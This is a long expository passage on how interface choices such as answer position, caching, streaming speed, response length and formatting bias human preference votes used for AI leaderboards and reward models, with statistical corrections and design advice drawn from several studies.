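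With random ordering, each model is on top in about half its comparisons, so the 72% of votes that go to the top completion regardless of content favor no model. But those votes still count toward the total, which shrinks the measured differences between models. If users who compare both completions prefer model A to model B 60% of the time, A's recorded win rate is 0.72 × 50% + 0.28 × 60%, or 52.8%. Its lead over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 2.8. Detecting a lead 0.28 times as large takes about 13 times as many votes (1/0.28²). By this estimate, Copilot Arena's 11,604 votes are as informative as about 910 votes from people who ignore position.

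The project's leaderboard is compressed. Its Bradley-Terry scores run from 0.07 for the best model, DeepSeek Coder, to −0.15 for the worst, GPT-4o mini, which implies that DeepSeek Coder would beat GPT-4o mini only about 55% of the time. If the simple model is right, users who actually compared the two models' answers would prefer DeepSeek Coder's about 70% of the time.

With enough votes, a ranking can still be correct despite this bias. Training a reward model on the same votes is riskier, because the model learns from individual choices. Half of the votes that position decides will match the user's preference by chance, and the other half leave 36% of all labels wrong. In the example of the tenant's formal and chatty emails, 73% of people prefer the formal one, and the true score gap is about 1. With this much position bias, the formal email would win 56% of votes and the fitted gap would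 be about 0.26, so the reward model would learn that people have little preference between the two.

Random order also does not make the remaining 28% representative. If users compare the completions mainly when both are short, the ranking will mostly reflect how well models write short completions.

Anyone judging a finished dataset should also ask whether the responses were shuffled before or after people voted. In the human votes analysed in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), the second response wins almost exactly half the time. That is evidence against position bias only if the recorded order is the one people saw. Shuffling stored votes produces an even split however biased the voters were, and it destroys the information needed to correct for the bias. Replacing people with AI judges doesn't solve the problem either. In the same study, Claude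 Sonnet 4.5 chose the second response more than 60% of the time.

### Adding position to the formula

If the log records position, the analysis can take it into account. In 1977, the statisticians Davidson and Beaver added a term to the Bradley-Terry model for order effects, which also covers home advantage in sport. When A is on top,

log-odds that A beats B = r(A) − r(B) + d

where d is the advantage of the top position. When B is on top, d is subtracted instead. If two equally good completions split 86 to 14, d is the logarithm of 0.86/0.14, or about 1.8. That is a huge advantage beside score differences of 0.2. *Bayesian Paired-Comparison with the bpcs Package* (2021) describes software that includes the term.

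Chi and colleagues fitted their leaderboard without a position term. They had already coded each vote by which model was on top, so the term would have been the intercept of their regression. Leaving it out shouldn't favour any model when the order is random, but it does mean more votes are needed. Without the term, the predicted result of every vote is close to a coin toss. Including it raises the predicted chance that the top completion wins, which leaves less variation unexplained. In the simple model, this reduces the number of votes needed from about 13 times to about 6 times the number needed without position bias.

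The formula assumes that position affects every model equally. An earlier post by Chi and colleagues, based on votes from October and November 2024, allows a rough test of this assumption. Users then chose the top completion 82% of the time. The post gives separate figures for two models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini Flash.

| | Win rate on top | Log-odds | Win rate below | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
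| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.7% | 1.87 | 23.4% | −1.19 |
| Gemini Flash | 85.0% | 1.73 | 12.8% | −1.92 |
| Gap | 1.7 points | 0.14 | 10.6 points | 0.73 |

If d were constant, the gap in log-odds would be about the same in both positions, but it is five times as large in the bottom position. Gemini Flash did better than the average model on top (85% against 82%) but worse on the bottom (12.8% against 18%), which a single position term can't reproduce. The simple model also fails, because it predicts equal gaps in percentage points.

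Some of this could be noise. According to the post, each model had at least 1,000 votes. Assuming 500 independent votes in each position, the two gaps differ by about 2.4 standard errors. Chance alone is unlikely to explain that difference, but the researchers may have picked these two models because the contrast was striking.

The two models may also have faced different opponents, since the project adopted a pairing rule that favoured fast pairs. A more varied set of opponents could produce part of this pattern by pulling both of a model's win rates towards 50%. Uniformly stronger opponents wouldn't produce it, because they would lower the model's log-odds of winning by the same amount in both positions.

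*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* describes a more flexible formula that treats a sports team at home and the same team away as two separate competitors. Applied here, it would allow the top position to give Sonnet an advantage of about 1.5 and Gemini Flash an advantage of about 1.8. However, it requires estimating twice as many scores, and it isn't obvious which of a model's two scores measures its quality. *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects* (2025) also treats a constant order effect as a limitation, and lets the effect vary with the strength of the competitors. Before choosing a formula, a team can learn a lot by printing each model's win rate in each position, as the November post did for two of its nine models.

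### Order effects in surveys, forums and search

In *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, Krosnick and Alwin (1987) tested a theory of why survey respondents favour the first options in a list. They analysed an experiment in the General Social Survey, which interviews a national sample of American adults. Respondents read a card listing 13 qualities and picked the three most desirable in a child. When good manners came first on the card, 26.4% of respondents picked it, compared with 10.1% when the order was reversed and it came last. Honesty fell from 65.7% to 48.4% when it moved from third to third from last.

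Krosnick and Alwin attribute the order effect to satisficing, in which people stop at the first acceptable answer instead of looking for the best one. The effect was generally larger among people with less schooling and smaller vocabularies, which fits this explanation. The two groups of respondents differed somewhat in education, but the researchers argue that this probably made the order effect look smaller than it was. They also considered random order as a remedy, but point out that it turns the bias into unreliability and leaves each person's answer distorted.

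The theory predicts the opposite effect when people hear the options, because the last one is freshest in their minds. *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally* (Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 548 experiments from Gallup telephone polls, each with two options. On average, respondents chose an option 2.19 percentage points more often when it came last. A voice assistant that reads out two answers might therefore favour the second.

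On the same measure, Copilot Arena's effect is 72 points, the difference between 86% and 14%. The order of two options usually has a much smaller effect, so other factors, such as the tool's unequal keys or programmers' habits, probably account for much of the bias. The comparison isn't quite fair, though, because Holbrook and colleagues found larger effects when questions were harder to understand and when the options were full sentences, and two blocks of code are harder to take in than either.

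Question-and-answer websites are closer to the chatbot case, since people there vote on long written answers. In August 2009, Stack Exchange switched from listing tied answers oldest first to listing them in random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (Burghardt, Hogg and Lerman, 2018) used the change as a natural experiment. It found that in votes on pairs of answers with the same score, the older answer was up to 30% more likely to win when it always came first than when the order was random. The advantage grew with the number of answers on the page. With about 15 answers, the older one won roughly 45% of the time when listed first and 35% in random order. This comparison understates the effect of position, because random order still puts the older answer first half the time.

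The researchers also ran a laboratory version in which paid workers chose the best answer to each question. With eight answers in random order, workers favoured the ones near the top. With only two, they favoured the second, and the researchers couldn't explain why. A team that has always shown its answers in one fixed order therefore can't safely guess which way to correct. When the page showed made-up popularity scores and sorted the answers by them, workers favoured the top answer even with only two. Once the researchers controlled for position, the scores made no significant difference. People may trust a list more when they think someone has ranked it, which is a reason to tell users that the order is random and to avoid labels like "recommended".

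Researchers who study web search have the same difficulty with clicks on results. They use click models, which are formulas that separate the chance that a person looked at a result from the chance that she liked it:

P(click) = P(looked) × P(liked, if looked)

This suggests another reading of the simple model for Copilot Arena. If 28% of users looked at both completions and the other 72% looked only at the top one, the votes would be the same as if 72% had preferred the easier key. We can't distinguish the two explanations from the votes alone, but the first calls for a layout that makes both completions easier to see, and the second calls for different keys.

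A second kind of click model, the cascade model, formalizes satisficing by assuming that the user reads from the top and accepts the first result that is good enough. In this model, quality should matter more on top, where every user judges the completion, than below, where users judge it only if they reject the one above. The figures for Sonnet and Gemini Flash show the reverse. Users accepted the two models at nearly the same rate on top, but below they accepted the better model nearly twice as often as the other. Two models are limited evidence, but the pattern looks more like users keeping the top completion by default and switching when the lower one is conspicuously better.

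### Choosing a layout

At a minimum, the software should randomize the order of the two answers for every comparison and record it, since a position term can't be estimated without that record. Holbrook and colleagues give survey organisations similar advice and note that most didn't follow it.

The two answers should be equally easy to choose, with the same kind of key (1 and 2, say, instead of Tab and Shift+Tab), buttons of the same size, and equal amounts of scrolling. Chi and colleagues had a good reason to use Tab and Shift+Tab, which let programmers vote without interrupting their work, and less familiar keys would probably have brought in fewer votes. But if equal keys had reduced the top completion's share from 86% to 60%, each vote would have carried about four times as much information in the simple model, even with a position term in both analyses. The tool could then have lost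 three-quarters of its votes and still collected as much information. A team that doesn't know whether its keys matter can give a random group of users equal keys and compare the results.

Repeating some pairs in reverse order shows how far position affects individual judgments, but people also change their minds for no apparent reason. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, asked survey respondents to choose between two profiles, such as political candidates, then repeated the identical choice shortly afterwards. Respondents chose the same profile only about 75% of the time. If judgments change this often when nothing has moved, a changed answer after a reversal doesn't prove position bias.

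The direction of the changes is more informative. Suppose 100 annotators judge the formal and chatty emails twice, with the order reversed the second time. Sixty choose the same email both times, 30 choose whichever is on top both times, and 10 choose whichever is below both times. Carelessness alone should produce the last two patterns about equally often, so the difference of 20 suggests a bias towards the top position. Paid annotators can judge a sample of pairs twice, with the two judgments far enough apart that they don't remember their first answer. The developer should keep both votes from everyone. If someone picks the top email twice, each email gets one win, which counts the same as a tie.

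## Streaming, caching and waiting time

Even when two answers appear in random order with equally convenient buttons, they can reach the reader at different speeds. Most chatbots stream their answers, showing the text as the model writes it, so one answer may be complete while the other is still growing. Some services also keep a cache of earlier answers to show again when someone repeats a question. Neither practice changes the words, but Termignon and colleagues, who run the French comparison site compar:IA, suspected that speed affects votes, and wrote that faster responses might seem more fluent or reliable. The best evidence on the question, which comes from their own site, suggests otherwise.

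### A cache that answered too quickly

In March 2026, compar:IA began caching answers to opening prompts to save money. If a model had answered the same prompt within roughly the past 48 hours, the software randomly chose whether to request a fresh answer or replay a stored one. Chen and colleagues used this random choice as a natural experiment in *Worth the Wait?*.

The developers meant replays to look like ordinary streaming. The software cut a long stored answer into about fifteen pieces and paused for 0.2 seconds after each, so the replay should have taken about three seconds. But the server waited for both answers in a comparison at once, and whenever one produced text, the server cancelled its wait for the other. These waits included a replay's pauses, so new text from the other answer cut them short. The median replay finished in 0.3 seconds, compared with 4.3 seconds for the median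 fresh answer to the same set of prompts. The developers fixed the fault in October 2026, five months after the study's data ends.

Chen and colleagues compared replays with fresh answers from the same model to the same prompt. Comparing all replays with all other answers would have been misleading, because a cache only helps with prompts that people repeat, and many of these were short questions, such as the capital of France. They reconstructed from the logs which answers could have come from the cache and found 11,699, of which 65% were replays. Ten prompts accounted for 62% of the 11,699 answers.

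Whether a visitor got a replay or a fresh answer seems to have been random. Within a model and prompt, replays and fresh answers went to visitors with similar histories at similar times of day, and they appeared equally often on each side of the screen. At least 93% of replays matched an earlier fresh answer word for word. Replays were about 1% longer than fresh answers, but longer answers tend to win on compar:IA, so the extra length should favor replays and can't explain the result that follows.

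Replays won only 22% of the 474 decisive votes (votes that picked a winner) between a replay and a fresh answer. After adjusting for the prompt, the pair of models and the week, Chen and colleagues estimate that replaying an answer lowered its chance of winning a decisive vote by 25.8 percentage points. The standard error is 4.4 points, so the plausible range is about 17 to 34 points.

### The same words, judged twice

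Because every replay repeats an earlier answer, the researchers could also compare votes on the same text in both forms. Among the 265 texts that received decisive votes in both, a text won on average 57% of its decisive votes when it streamed and 29% when it appeared almost at once. Selecting texts this way does not give a random sample, but the comparison rules out differences in wording as the cause.

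Visitors could also attach labels to their votes, such as "complete", "superficial" or "incorrect". For the same text, they were 23 points less likely to call a replay complete, 12 points more likely to call it superficial and 7 points more likely to call it incorrect. Visitors choose these optional labels along with the vote, so the labels may only justify a choice already made. The differences are still a problem for anyone who treats such labels as a record of factual errors. User reports of non-factual answers, like those behind GPT-4's reward models, could include complaints about accuracy that have more to do with how the answer was delivered.

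A replay might lose only because the answer next to it is visibly being written. To separate this relative penalty from an absolute one, Chen and colleagues examined visitors' thumbs reactions to individual answers. In some conversations both answers were replays, so neither had the advantage of streaming.

| Answer and its neighbour | Thumbs-up | Thumbs-down |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh, beside a fresh answer | 5.6% | 1.5% |
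| Replay, beside a replay | 1.4 points lower | 0.9 points higher |
| Replay, beside a fresh answer | 3.0 points lower | 2.1 points higher |
| Fresh, beside a replay | No significant change | No significant change |

Nearly half of the penalty remained when both answers appeared at once, so a chatbot that shows a single cached answer may also get worse ratings for it. This is an extrapolation, because compar:IA never showed an answer on its own.

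### Allowing for votes that replays provoked

Replays might also have changed who cast a decisive vote. Across all conversations, they had no detectable effect on whether visitors cast a final vote, but among those who did, having one replay and one fresh answer made a tie about 10 percentage points less likely. Some decisive votes may therefore exist only because of the replay. Chen and colleagues used Lee bounds to estimate how far these extra votes could have moved the result.

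In conversations where only one answer could have come from the cache, decisive votes followed 32.2% of replays and 29.0% of fresh answers. If replays added decisive votes and never removed any, about 10% of the decisive votes in the replay group were extra. The answer that could have been cached won 20.6% of the votes when it was replayed and 51.7% when it was fresh.

- If every extra vote went against the replay, removing them raises its win rate to about 23%, and the penalty is 29 points.
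- If every extra vote went to the replay, removing them lowers its win rate to about 12%, and the penalty is 40 points.

Sampling error widens this range to between 20 and 52 points. The method assumes that replays push every visitor's voting in the same direction, which may not be true. A simpler check, which counts a tie as half a win and includes everyone who voted, does not need this assumption, and replays still scored 15.9 points lower.

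### Answers that stream slowly

The effect of waiting time on preferences is hard to isolate because slow answers are often long and often come from strong models. Chen and colleagues therefore measured how much longer each answer took than usual for that model and answer length. They then used only the part of this delay that varied with how slowly the same model was answering other visitors that day, since such congestion should have little to do with what a particular visitor asked.

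In 324,029 conversations where both answers were freshly generated, the slower answer had no detectable advantage. The congestion estimate of the effect of doubling the wait ranges from a loss of 5.4 points to a gain of 1.4. This is good evidence that slower answers don't get a large advantage, but weak evidence that they have no disadvantage. An alternative analysis, which didn't account for which model appeared on which side, found a significant loss for slower answers.

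Longer waits had a clearer effect on whether visitors continued the conversation. About 23% asked a follow-up question after the first exchange, and each doubling of the wait reduced that share by about 1.3 percentage points. The decline was concentrated among the slowest answers. The follow-up rate was nearly the same across median waits of 10 to 40 seconds, but in the slowest tenth of conversations, where the median wait was 111 seconds, it was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest tenth.

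People on a comparison site know they are testing models, so the researchers looked for the same pattern in WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free ChatGPT service between April 2023 and July 2025. Users sent another message after 39% of the 4.4 million replies, and congestion that roughly doubled the wait lowered this rate by about 1.2 percentage points. The estimate compares models used in the same hour, which removes changes in demand that affect every model. However, the effect came mainly from the old GPT-3.5 models, and the congestion estimates for GPT-4-class models and for American users were too imprecise to show a drop.

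Fewer follow-up questions can also mean that people got what they needed. But congestion doesn't make answers more satisfying, so when it reduces follow-ups, it's more likely that people gave up.

### Why votes miss the cost of waiting

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two scores, so a wait that lowers both answers' scores by the same amount doesn't change the predicted vote. A leaderboard could therefore rank two slow models correctly even if both drive people away. The interface may also delay both answers when only one model is slow. On compar:IA, for example, neither answer appears until both models have started responding.

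Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't have this problem, since visitors can rate each answer separately, but slow delivery distorts them in another way. Chen and colleagues found that when one answer was slow, the other received more thumbs-up, because visitors could react to it while they waited.

Delay can also affect whether users vote at all. In Copilot Arena, where users had to wait for both completions, Chi and colleagues found that users were less likely to accept either one when the slower one took longer. The project cut the median wait from 1.61 to 1.07 seconds by favouring fast pairs. Even a second matters because programmers can keep typing while they wait. On compar:IA, where people are waiting for an answer to their question, delays caused by congestion had no detectable effect on whether they voted.

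The missing Copilot Arena votes create a selection effect. Slow pairs get fewer votes per showing, and those votes come from users who were willing to wait. The pairing rule increases the number of votes overall but makes slow pairs even rarer. A team that uses such a rule should record the probability of showing each pair so it can later correct the imbalance.

### Waiting for the first word

A laboratory experiment, *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to contradict the congestion results. It assigned 240 people to a chatbot that waited 2, 9 or 20 seconds before showing its first word. In every condition, the text then streamed at 25 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. Each participant completed three tasks that involved either creating something, such as a slogan, or giving advice, then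 rated the chatbot's responses on seven-point scales.

People who waited 2 seconds rated the responses as less thoughtful (5.76 on average) than people who waited 9 seconds (6.09) or 20 seconds (6.11). They also rated the responses as less useful than the 9-second group did (6.19 against 6.44). Ratings of clarity, relevance, understanding and trustworthiness didn't differ significantly between the groups, nor did the number of prompts people sent or how often they copied or regenerated text. Of the 140 participants who noticed a delay, 43 took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing, and 63 said it made little or no difference.

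These effects are small, and the usefulness result is one of several comparisons, so it could be due to chance. The researchers also excluded 63 people whose typical wait was more than 20% over the assigned time. That rule allowed an overrun of 0.4 seconds in the shortest condition but 4 seconds in the longest, so the remaining groups may not be fully comparable.

The two studies also involved different kinds of delay. Tan and colleagues delayed the first word and kept the streaming pace constant, whereas congestion on compar:IA lengthened the whole time to the last word. A short pause before an answer may suggest thought in a way that slow streaming doesn't. The laboratory participants also had assigned tasks to finish, so they had a reason to keep asking questions even if the delay annoyed them, while visitors to compar:IA can simply leave.

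Developers could exploit the thoughtfulness effect by delaying answers on purpose. Tan and colleagues warn that people may mistake an artificial pause for careful reasoning. Deliberate delays would also corrupt the data, because a team could raise its ratings by adjusting the delay without improving its answers.

### Why instant answers lose

One explanation for the replay penalty is that people value work they can see. *The Labor Illusion* (Buell and Norton, 2011) asked 266 people to search for flights on a simulated travel site. While they waited, some saw only a progress bar, and others also saw a changing list of the sites the service was supposedly searching. Both groups got the same search results, but those who saw the list rated the service's value higher (5.36 versus 4.96 on a seven-point scale). The list raised ratings at every wait from 10 to 60 seconds, although ratings tended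 to fall as waits grew longer.

In a second experiment, 118 people used an instant site and a slower one, then chose between them. When the slower site displayed its work, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after 60 seconds. Without the display, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after 60. A streaming answer may work like the list of sites, since the reader watches it take shape. A replay removes that display.

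Another explanation is that streaming makes text easier to read. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (Zhou, Gallagher and Sterman, 2025) showed 297 people AI-written continuations of stories and business documents at different speeds. Readers were most comfortable with 600 words a minute, slightly faster than people usually read, and rated the text's quality highest at that speed. They preferred it to both 160 words a minute and 6,000, which is close to instant. The effect on perceived quality was small, though, so easier reading would have to matter much more on compar:IA to account for the whole penalty.

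Visitors may also take a replay for a stock answer that wasn't written for them. They might then skim it or assume that it ignores the details of their question. This would fit the complaints that replays were superficial, and the larger penalty replays received when shown beside a visibly new answer. But a preference for visible effort would produce the same pattern.

If streaming helps mainly by making answers easier to read, its effect should be small for one-line answers and grow with length. The estimated penalty was 19 points for short answers, 34 for medium ones and 48 for long ones. But the first two estimates are very imprecise, and Chen and colleagues found no significant steady trend with length. Easier reading probably contributes, but we can't tell from these data how much.

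Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that could separate the explanations. Everyone would see the same answers, some at a readable pace and some mostly in a final burst, and half the readers would learn that software sets the pace regardless of how much computation an answer took. This information should shrink the penalty if the penalty comes from beliefs about effort, but make no difference if it comes from ease of reading.

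### Choosing how answers arrive

The most direct way to remove differences in delivery is to show both answers at the same speed. The server stores each answer as the model writes it and releases the text at a fixed rate, as Tan and colleagues' system did. Cached answers can be released the same way. The rate is hard to choose. At 600 words a minute, a 400-word answer takes 40 seconds to appear, which will irritate anyone who wanted to skim it. If a model writes more slowly than the chosen rate, its answer will stall partway through unless the server buffers some text before releasing any.

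Holding both answers until they are complete is simpler and works well for short pieces of code, but the wait becomes a burden with long chatbot answers. The median visitor to compar:IA waited 26 seconds for the slower of two answers, and under this rule would have had nothing to read during that time. Seeing both answers appear at once after such a wait may lower people's opinion of both. This shouldn't favour either answer in a vote, but it could lower thumbs ratings and make them hard to compare with ratings from an ordinary streaming product.

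The third option is to let delivery vary, log it and include it in the analysis. For the cache, the formula would be

log-odds that A beats B = r(A) − r(B) + b × (R(A) − R(B))

where R is 1 for a replay and 0 for a fresh answer. If replays and fresh answers are equally good on average, the 22% win rate on compar:IA implies that b is about −1.3. That is enough to reverse many real preferences. In the example of the tenant's emails, 73% of people prefer the formal draft to the chatty one when both arrive in the same way. If the formal draft came from the cache and the chatty one streamed, the formula predicts that only about 43% would choose it.

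This correction works for compar:IA because a random draw decided which answers were replays. Without randomisation, a delivery term can absorb real differences in quality. Chi and colleagues added each model's response time to their Bradley-Terry model and found that slower completions did slightly worse, with an estimate of −0.17 and an interval that just reached zero. But Copilot Arena showed both completions at once, so users couldn't tell which one had caused the wait. If the association is real, it must reflect something else about the slower completions, and adjusting for response time might remove a difference that users cared about. A team that wants to model delivery should therefore randomise it for at least a small share of comparisons.

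The log also has to record what people saw, which can differ from what the designers intended. compar:IA's code contained pauses to imitate streaming, but the recorded times show that replays were nearly instant. Its designers' paper describes the two answers as appearing simultaneously once generated, although according to the source code, fresh answers streamed at their own speeds. Besides the timing of each answer, it helps to log whether the answer came from a cache and whether the screen displayed the model's reasoning. It is best to record the times in the user's browser, since a server can't detect a slow connection. Anyone training on compar:IA's public data can at least drop the replays, which are marked in the dataset.

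### When delivery should count

Whether delivery is a confound depends on what the data are for. It is a confound in reward model training. If people reject an email because it came from a cache, training attributes the rejection to the words, as it did with the draft that a small screen cut off. Delivery is also a confound for a leaderboard that claims to compare the quality of models' writing.

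For a company deciding which chatbot to launch, delivery belongs in the evaluation because customers will experience the speed as well as the text, provided the test reproduces the speeds they will get. A model that was slow on compar:IA because its provider was overloaded may be fast on the company's own servers. Side-by-side votes are also the wrong way to measure the effect of a wait that affects both answers. The company would learn more by giving randomly chosen users a faster or slower version of the same chatbot and comparing how many finish their task and how many ask another question.

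## Response length and formatting defaults

Streaming and caching affect how quickly an answer reaches the reader. Other defaults affect how long the answer is, how much of it fits on the screen and how it looks. A designer may set these defaults to save money or space, but each can change which answer the reader chooses.

| Default | How it can change a judgment |
|---|---|
| Token limit (the maximum length of an answer) | A low limit cuts wordy models off mid-answer and leaves terse ones untouched |
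| System prompt (standing instructions that a model receives before the user's message) | "Be concise" or "explain in detail" changes the length of every answer |
| Collapsed text | People may judge only the part above a "show more" button |
| Panel height | In a short panel, people have to scroll to finish a long answer |
| Rendering | Markdown, a plain-text code for headings, bold and bullets, looks tidy on a screen that renders it and messy on one that doesn't |

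Arena runs a website where visitors vote between anonymous chatbots. Its policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), lets the company behind a model choose the model's system prompt, so a model's rank there may partly reflect a well-chosen prompt. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking based on side-by-side votes in the company's own chat application, which renders Markdown. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini often answered without Markdown, and Scale AI didn't prompt them to add it. Both ranked low. Adjusting for formatting moved o3 from ninth place to fifth.

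### More content or less reading

Suppose the tenant compares a short draft of her boiler email with a long one and picks the long one. She may have noticed that it gives the landlord a deadline for the repair, or she may have skimmed both and assumed that the longer one was more thorough. The log records the same vote in both cases. In the first case, she prefers more content, which a reward model should learn, but a model trained on many votes of the second kind will learn to pad its emails.

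Longer answers tend to win. In Scale AI's data, an answer 2,000 tokens longer than its rival won 67% of the time, and one 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Across 49,865 human votes from Arena, preferred answers averaged 192 words and rejected ones 160 (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025, *From Lists to Emojis*). Neither result shows why people chose the longer answer.

Some evidence suggests that evaluators use length as a shortcut for judging quality. *Style Over Substance* (2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short. Evaluators can see at a glance that an answer is short, but finding an error takes reading and often checking. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical answers, the winning responses were also longer, and preference scores were inversely related to the qualities that matter most for patient safety. This doesn't prove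 that length misled anyone, because the longer answers may have been better in other ways.

People don't always want more text, either. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026), which measures how far chatbots exceed the shortest sufficient answer, cites earlier evidence that users often prefer short answers for simple tasks. A clearer counterexample is Copilot Arena's code-editing tool, in which programmers highlighted code, typed an instruction and chose between two proposed edits. After about 3,000 votes on six models, Arena reported that people tended to prefer shorter responses.

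This result rests on six data points, one average length per model, and Arena warns that length may have been correlated with model quality. If the best model happened to write short edits, the same pattern would appear even if nobody cared about length. Still, code could plausibly differ from chat because a programmer has to check every changed line and then maintain it, whereas the reader of a chatbot answer can ignore an extra paragraph.

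### How much people read

In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked mouse movements and used webcams to estimate where 59 online workers looked as they read and judged chatbot answers. The workers asked questions about topics they had picked. Some workers saw a single answer, and others compared two side by side. Long answers scrolled inside a fixed box.

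Readers looked mostly at the early part of an answer. They reached the end of short answers quickly and reread them, but spent more of their time near the beginning of longer ones. They focused on the opening words of the right-hand answer, but on the left-hand one they looked mostly around the end of the first line and the start of the next few. They also got through the left-hand answer faster.

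Individuals varied a great deal, and some barely read the answers. Ordinary users may read even less, because the researchers required at least 90 seconds per task and screened workers partly on how much text they had viewed. The webcam estimates are also rough, so the exact positions are less reliable than the general pattern.

Models that used only the text predicted the preferred answer about 55% of the time, while one that also used gaze and mouse data did so 64% of the time. People were more likely to prefer an answer the further they read into it. Chang and colleagues suggest that people finish the answers they like, but reading further could also make people like an answer more, since they can't give it credit for paragraphs they never reached. Either way, a team that logs how far each person scrolled can check whether votes favour long answers even among people who saw only the first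 few lines.

### Splitting answers into claims

An interface can make long answers easier to compare. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng et al., 2025) presents a tool that uses GPT-4 to split each answer into short claims that make one point each. The tool lists the two sets of claims side by side, shows the less relevant ones in paler grey, and connects similar claims with a line labelled with a keyword. Hovering over a claim highlights its match and the original sentence. Annotators can still read the full answers, and can open or close the lists.

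In the main test, 160 people each judged five pairs of answers with the tool and five with an ordinary side-by-side display. The researchers counted a judgment as accurate if it matched the label in a public Anthropic dataset. With the tool, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 66.3%, and judgments took 18 seconds longer on average. Accuracy rose 6.4 percentage points among the 138 people who were less than fully certain of some answers.

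Those extra seconds may be worthwhile. If errors are random, this improvement should make each vote about twice as informative, by the same calculation as for position bias ((66.3 − 50)² / (61.6 − 50)² ≈ 2). The tool would then yield more information per second whenever an ordinary comparison takes longer than 18 seconds. The estimate is rough because the accuracy gain is uncertain and the study used only ten pairs of answers.

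The test can't show whether the tool reduces length bias, because the researchers removed short answers and pairs whose lengths differed by more than 30 words to keep a preference for wordy answers from affecting the results. Showing claims in two lists might make length more noticeable, since the longer answer will usually have more entries. The reference labels also came from people who had read ordinary text, so if they took shortcuts, matching their labels doesn't prove careful judgment.

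Letting an AI model decide which claims to fade also gives it some influence over the vote. In a second test with 36 people, accuracy was 66.7% with the full tool, 65.7% without the linking lines and about 63% without the fading. With roughly a hundred judgments per version, those differences could easily be chance. Shi and colleagues say the design doesn't suit judgments of tone, style or coherence, which depend on the whole text. The tool seems most useful for paid annotators comparing long factual answers, and least useful for the tenant's email, where tone matters and she can read both drafts in a minute.

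### How a small tilt grows in training

A modest preference for length in the data can become a strong one in the reward model. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced this through the whole RLHF process in *A Long Way to Go*, using small models from that year. They used three datasets: question answering with human labels, Stack Exchange answers ranked by upvotes, and AI-generated dialogues with automatic labels.

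| | Human-labelled answers | Stack Exchange | AI-generated dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was the preferred one | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average answer before and after RLHF, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
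| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

To find how much of the gain was not due to length, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token length ranges and measured how much the reward rose within each group. For the human-labelled data, nearly all of the improvement came from longer answers. Length explains less of the gain for Stack Exchange, which may be because those answers started close to the length limit.

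For the last row, the researchers replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The resulting chatbots did about as well as those trained on preferences. AI judges decided these win rates, and they may favour longer answers. But picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% to 57% of comparisons, even though those picks were often longer than the answers from length-only training. Rewarding length must therefore have changed the writing in other ways too.

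In the human-labelled data, the longer answer won only 55.7% of the time, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models were unsure about most training pairs, and that the models' confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly followed length. Length is easy to learn, so it can dominate the scores if the other reasons for people's choices are hard to learn.

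Zhang and colleagues showed that very little data can create a formatting bias of this kind. They started from a set of about 71,600 comparisons, removed every example containing lists or bold text, and trained a reward model on the rest. They then tested it on 200 pairs of answers that were identical except that one had a list. It preferred the list 51% of the time. Next they added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one was the same answer without it. When these made up 0.7% of the data, at most about 500 pairs, the reward model preferred lists 77.5% of the time. Even 0.14% raised the figure to 71.5%. Adding 0.7% of similar pairs for bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%. Chatbots trained with the biased reward models used more lists and bold text.

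The added pairs differed only in format and always favored the same one. Real votes are less uniform, so 500 of them would probably do less harm. But a rendering fault that made unformatted answers hard to read for a few days could still produce hundreds of votes in the same direction, and a check on the overall win rate would be unlikely to catch them.

### Adding length to the regression

Leaderboards usually deal with length after the votes are in. The best-known method comes from LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the research group that then ran Arena as Chatbot Arena. It adds terms for style to the Bradley-Terry formula, much as Davidson and Beaver added one for position. With length alone, the formula is

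log-odds that A beats B = r(A) − r(B) + g × D

where D starts as

(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

and g measures how strongly length influences votes. Dividing by the total makes the difference proportional. Answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, and answers of 500 and 520 tokens by only 0.02. LMSYS then rescales D so that its coefficient can be compared with those for other features, and adds similar terms for the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages.

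When LMSYS included all four features in the formula, length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. When LMSYS left length out, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, presumably because answers with lists also tend to be longer. A large coefficient for one feature may therefore reflect another feature that the analyst left out.

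Suppose a verbose model wins 60% of its votes against a terse one, and its answers are one unit longer on the rescaled measure. A 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.405. Length accounts for 0.249 of this, so the correction leaves 0.156, which corresponds to a win rate of 54%.

| Verbose model's extra length | Its predicted win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 54% |
| One unit | 60% |
| Two units | 66% |

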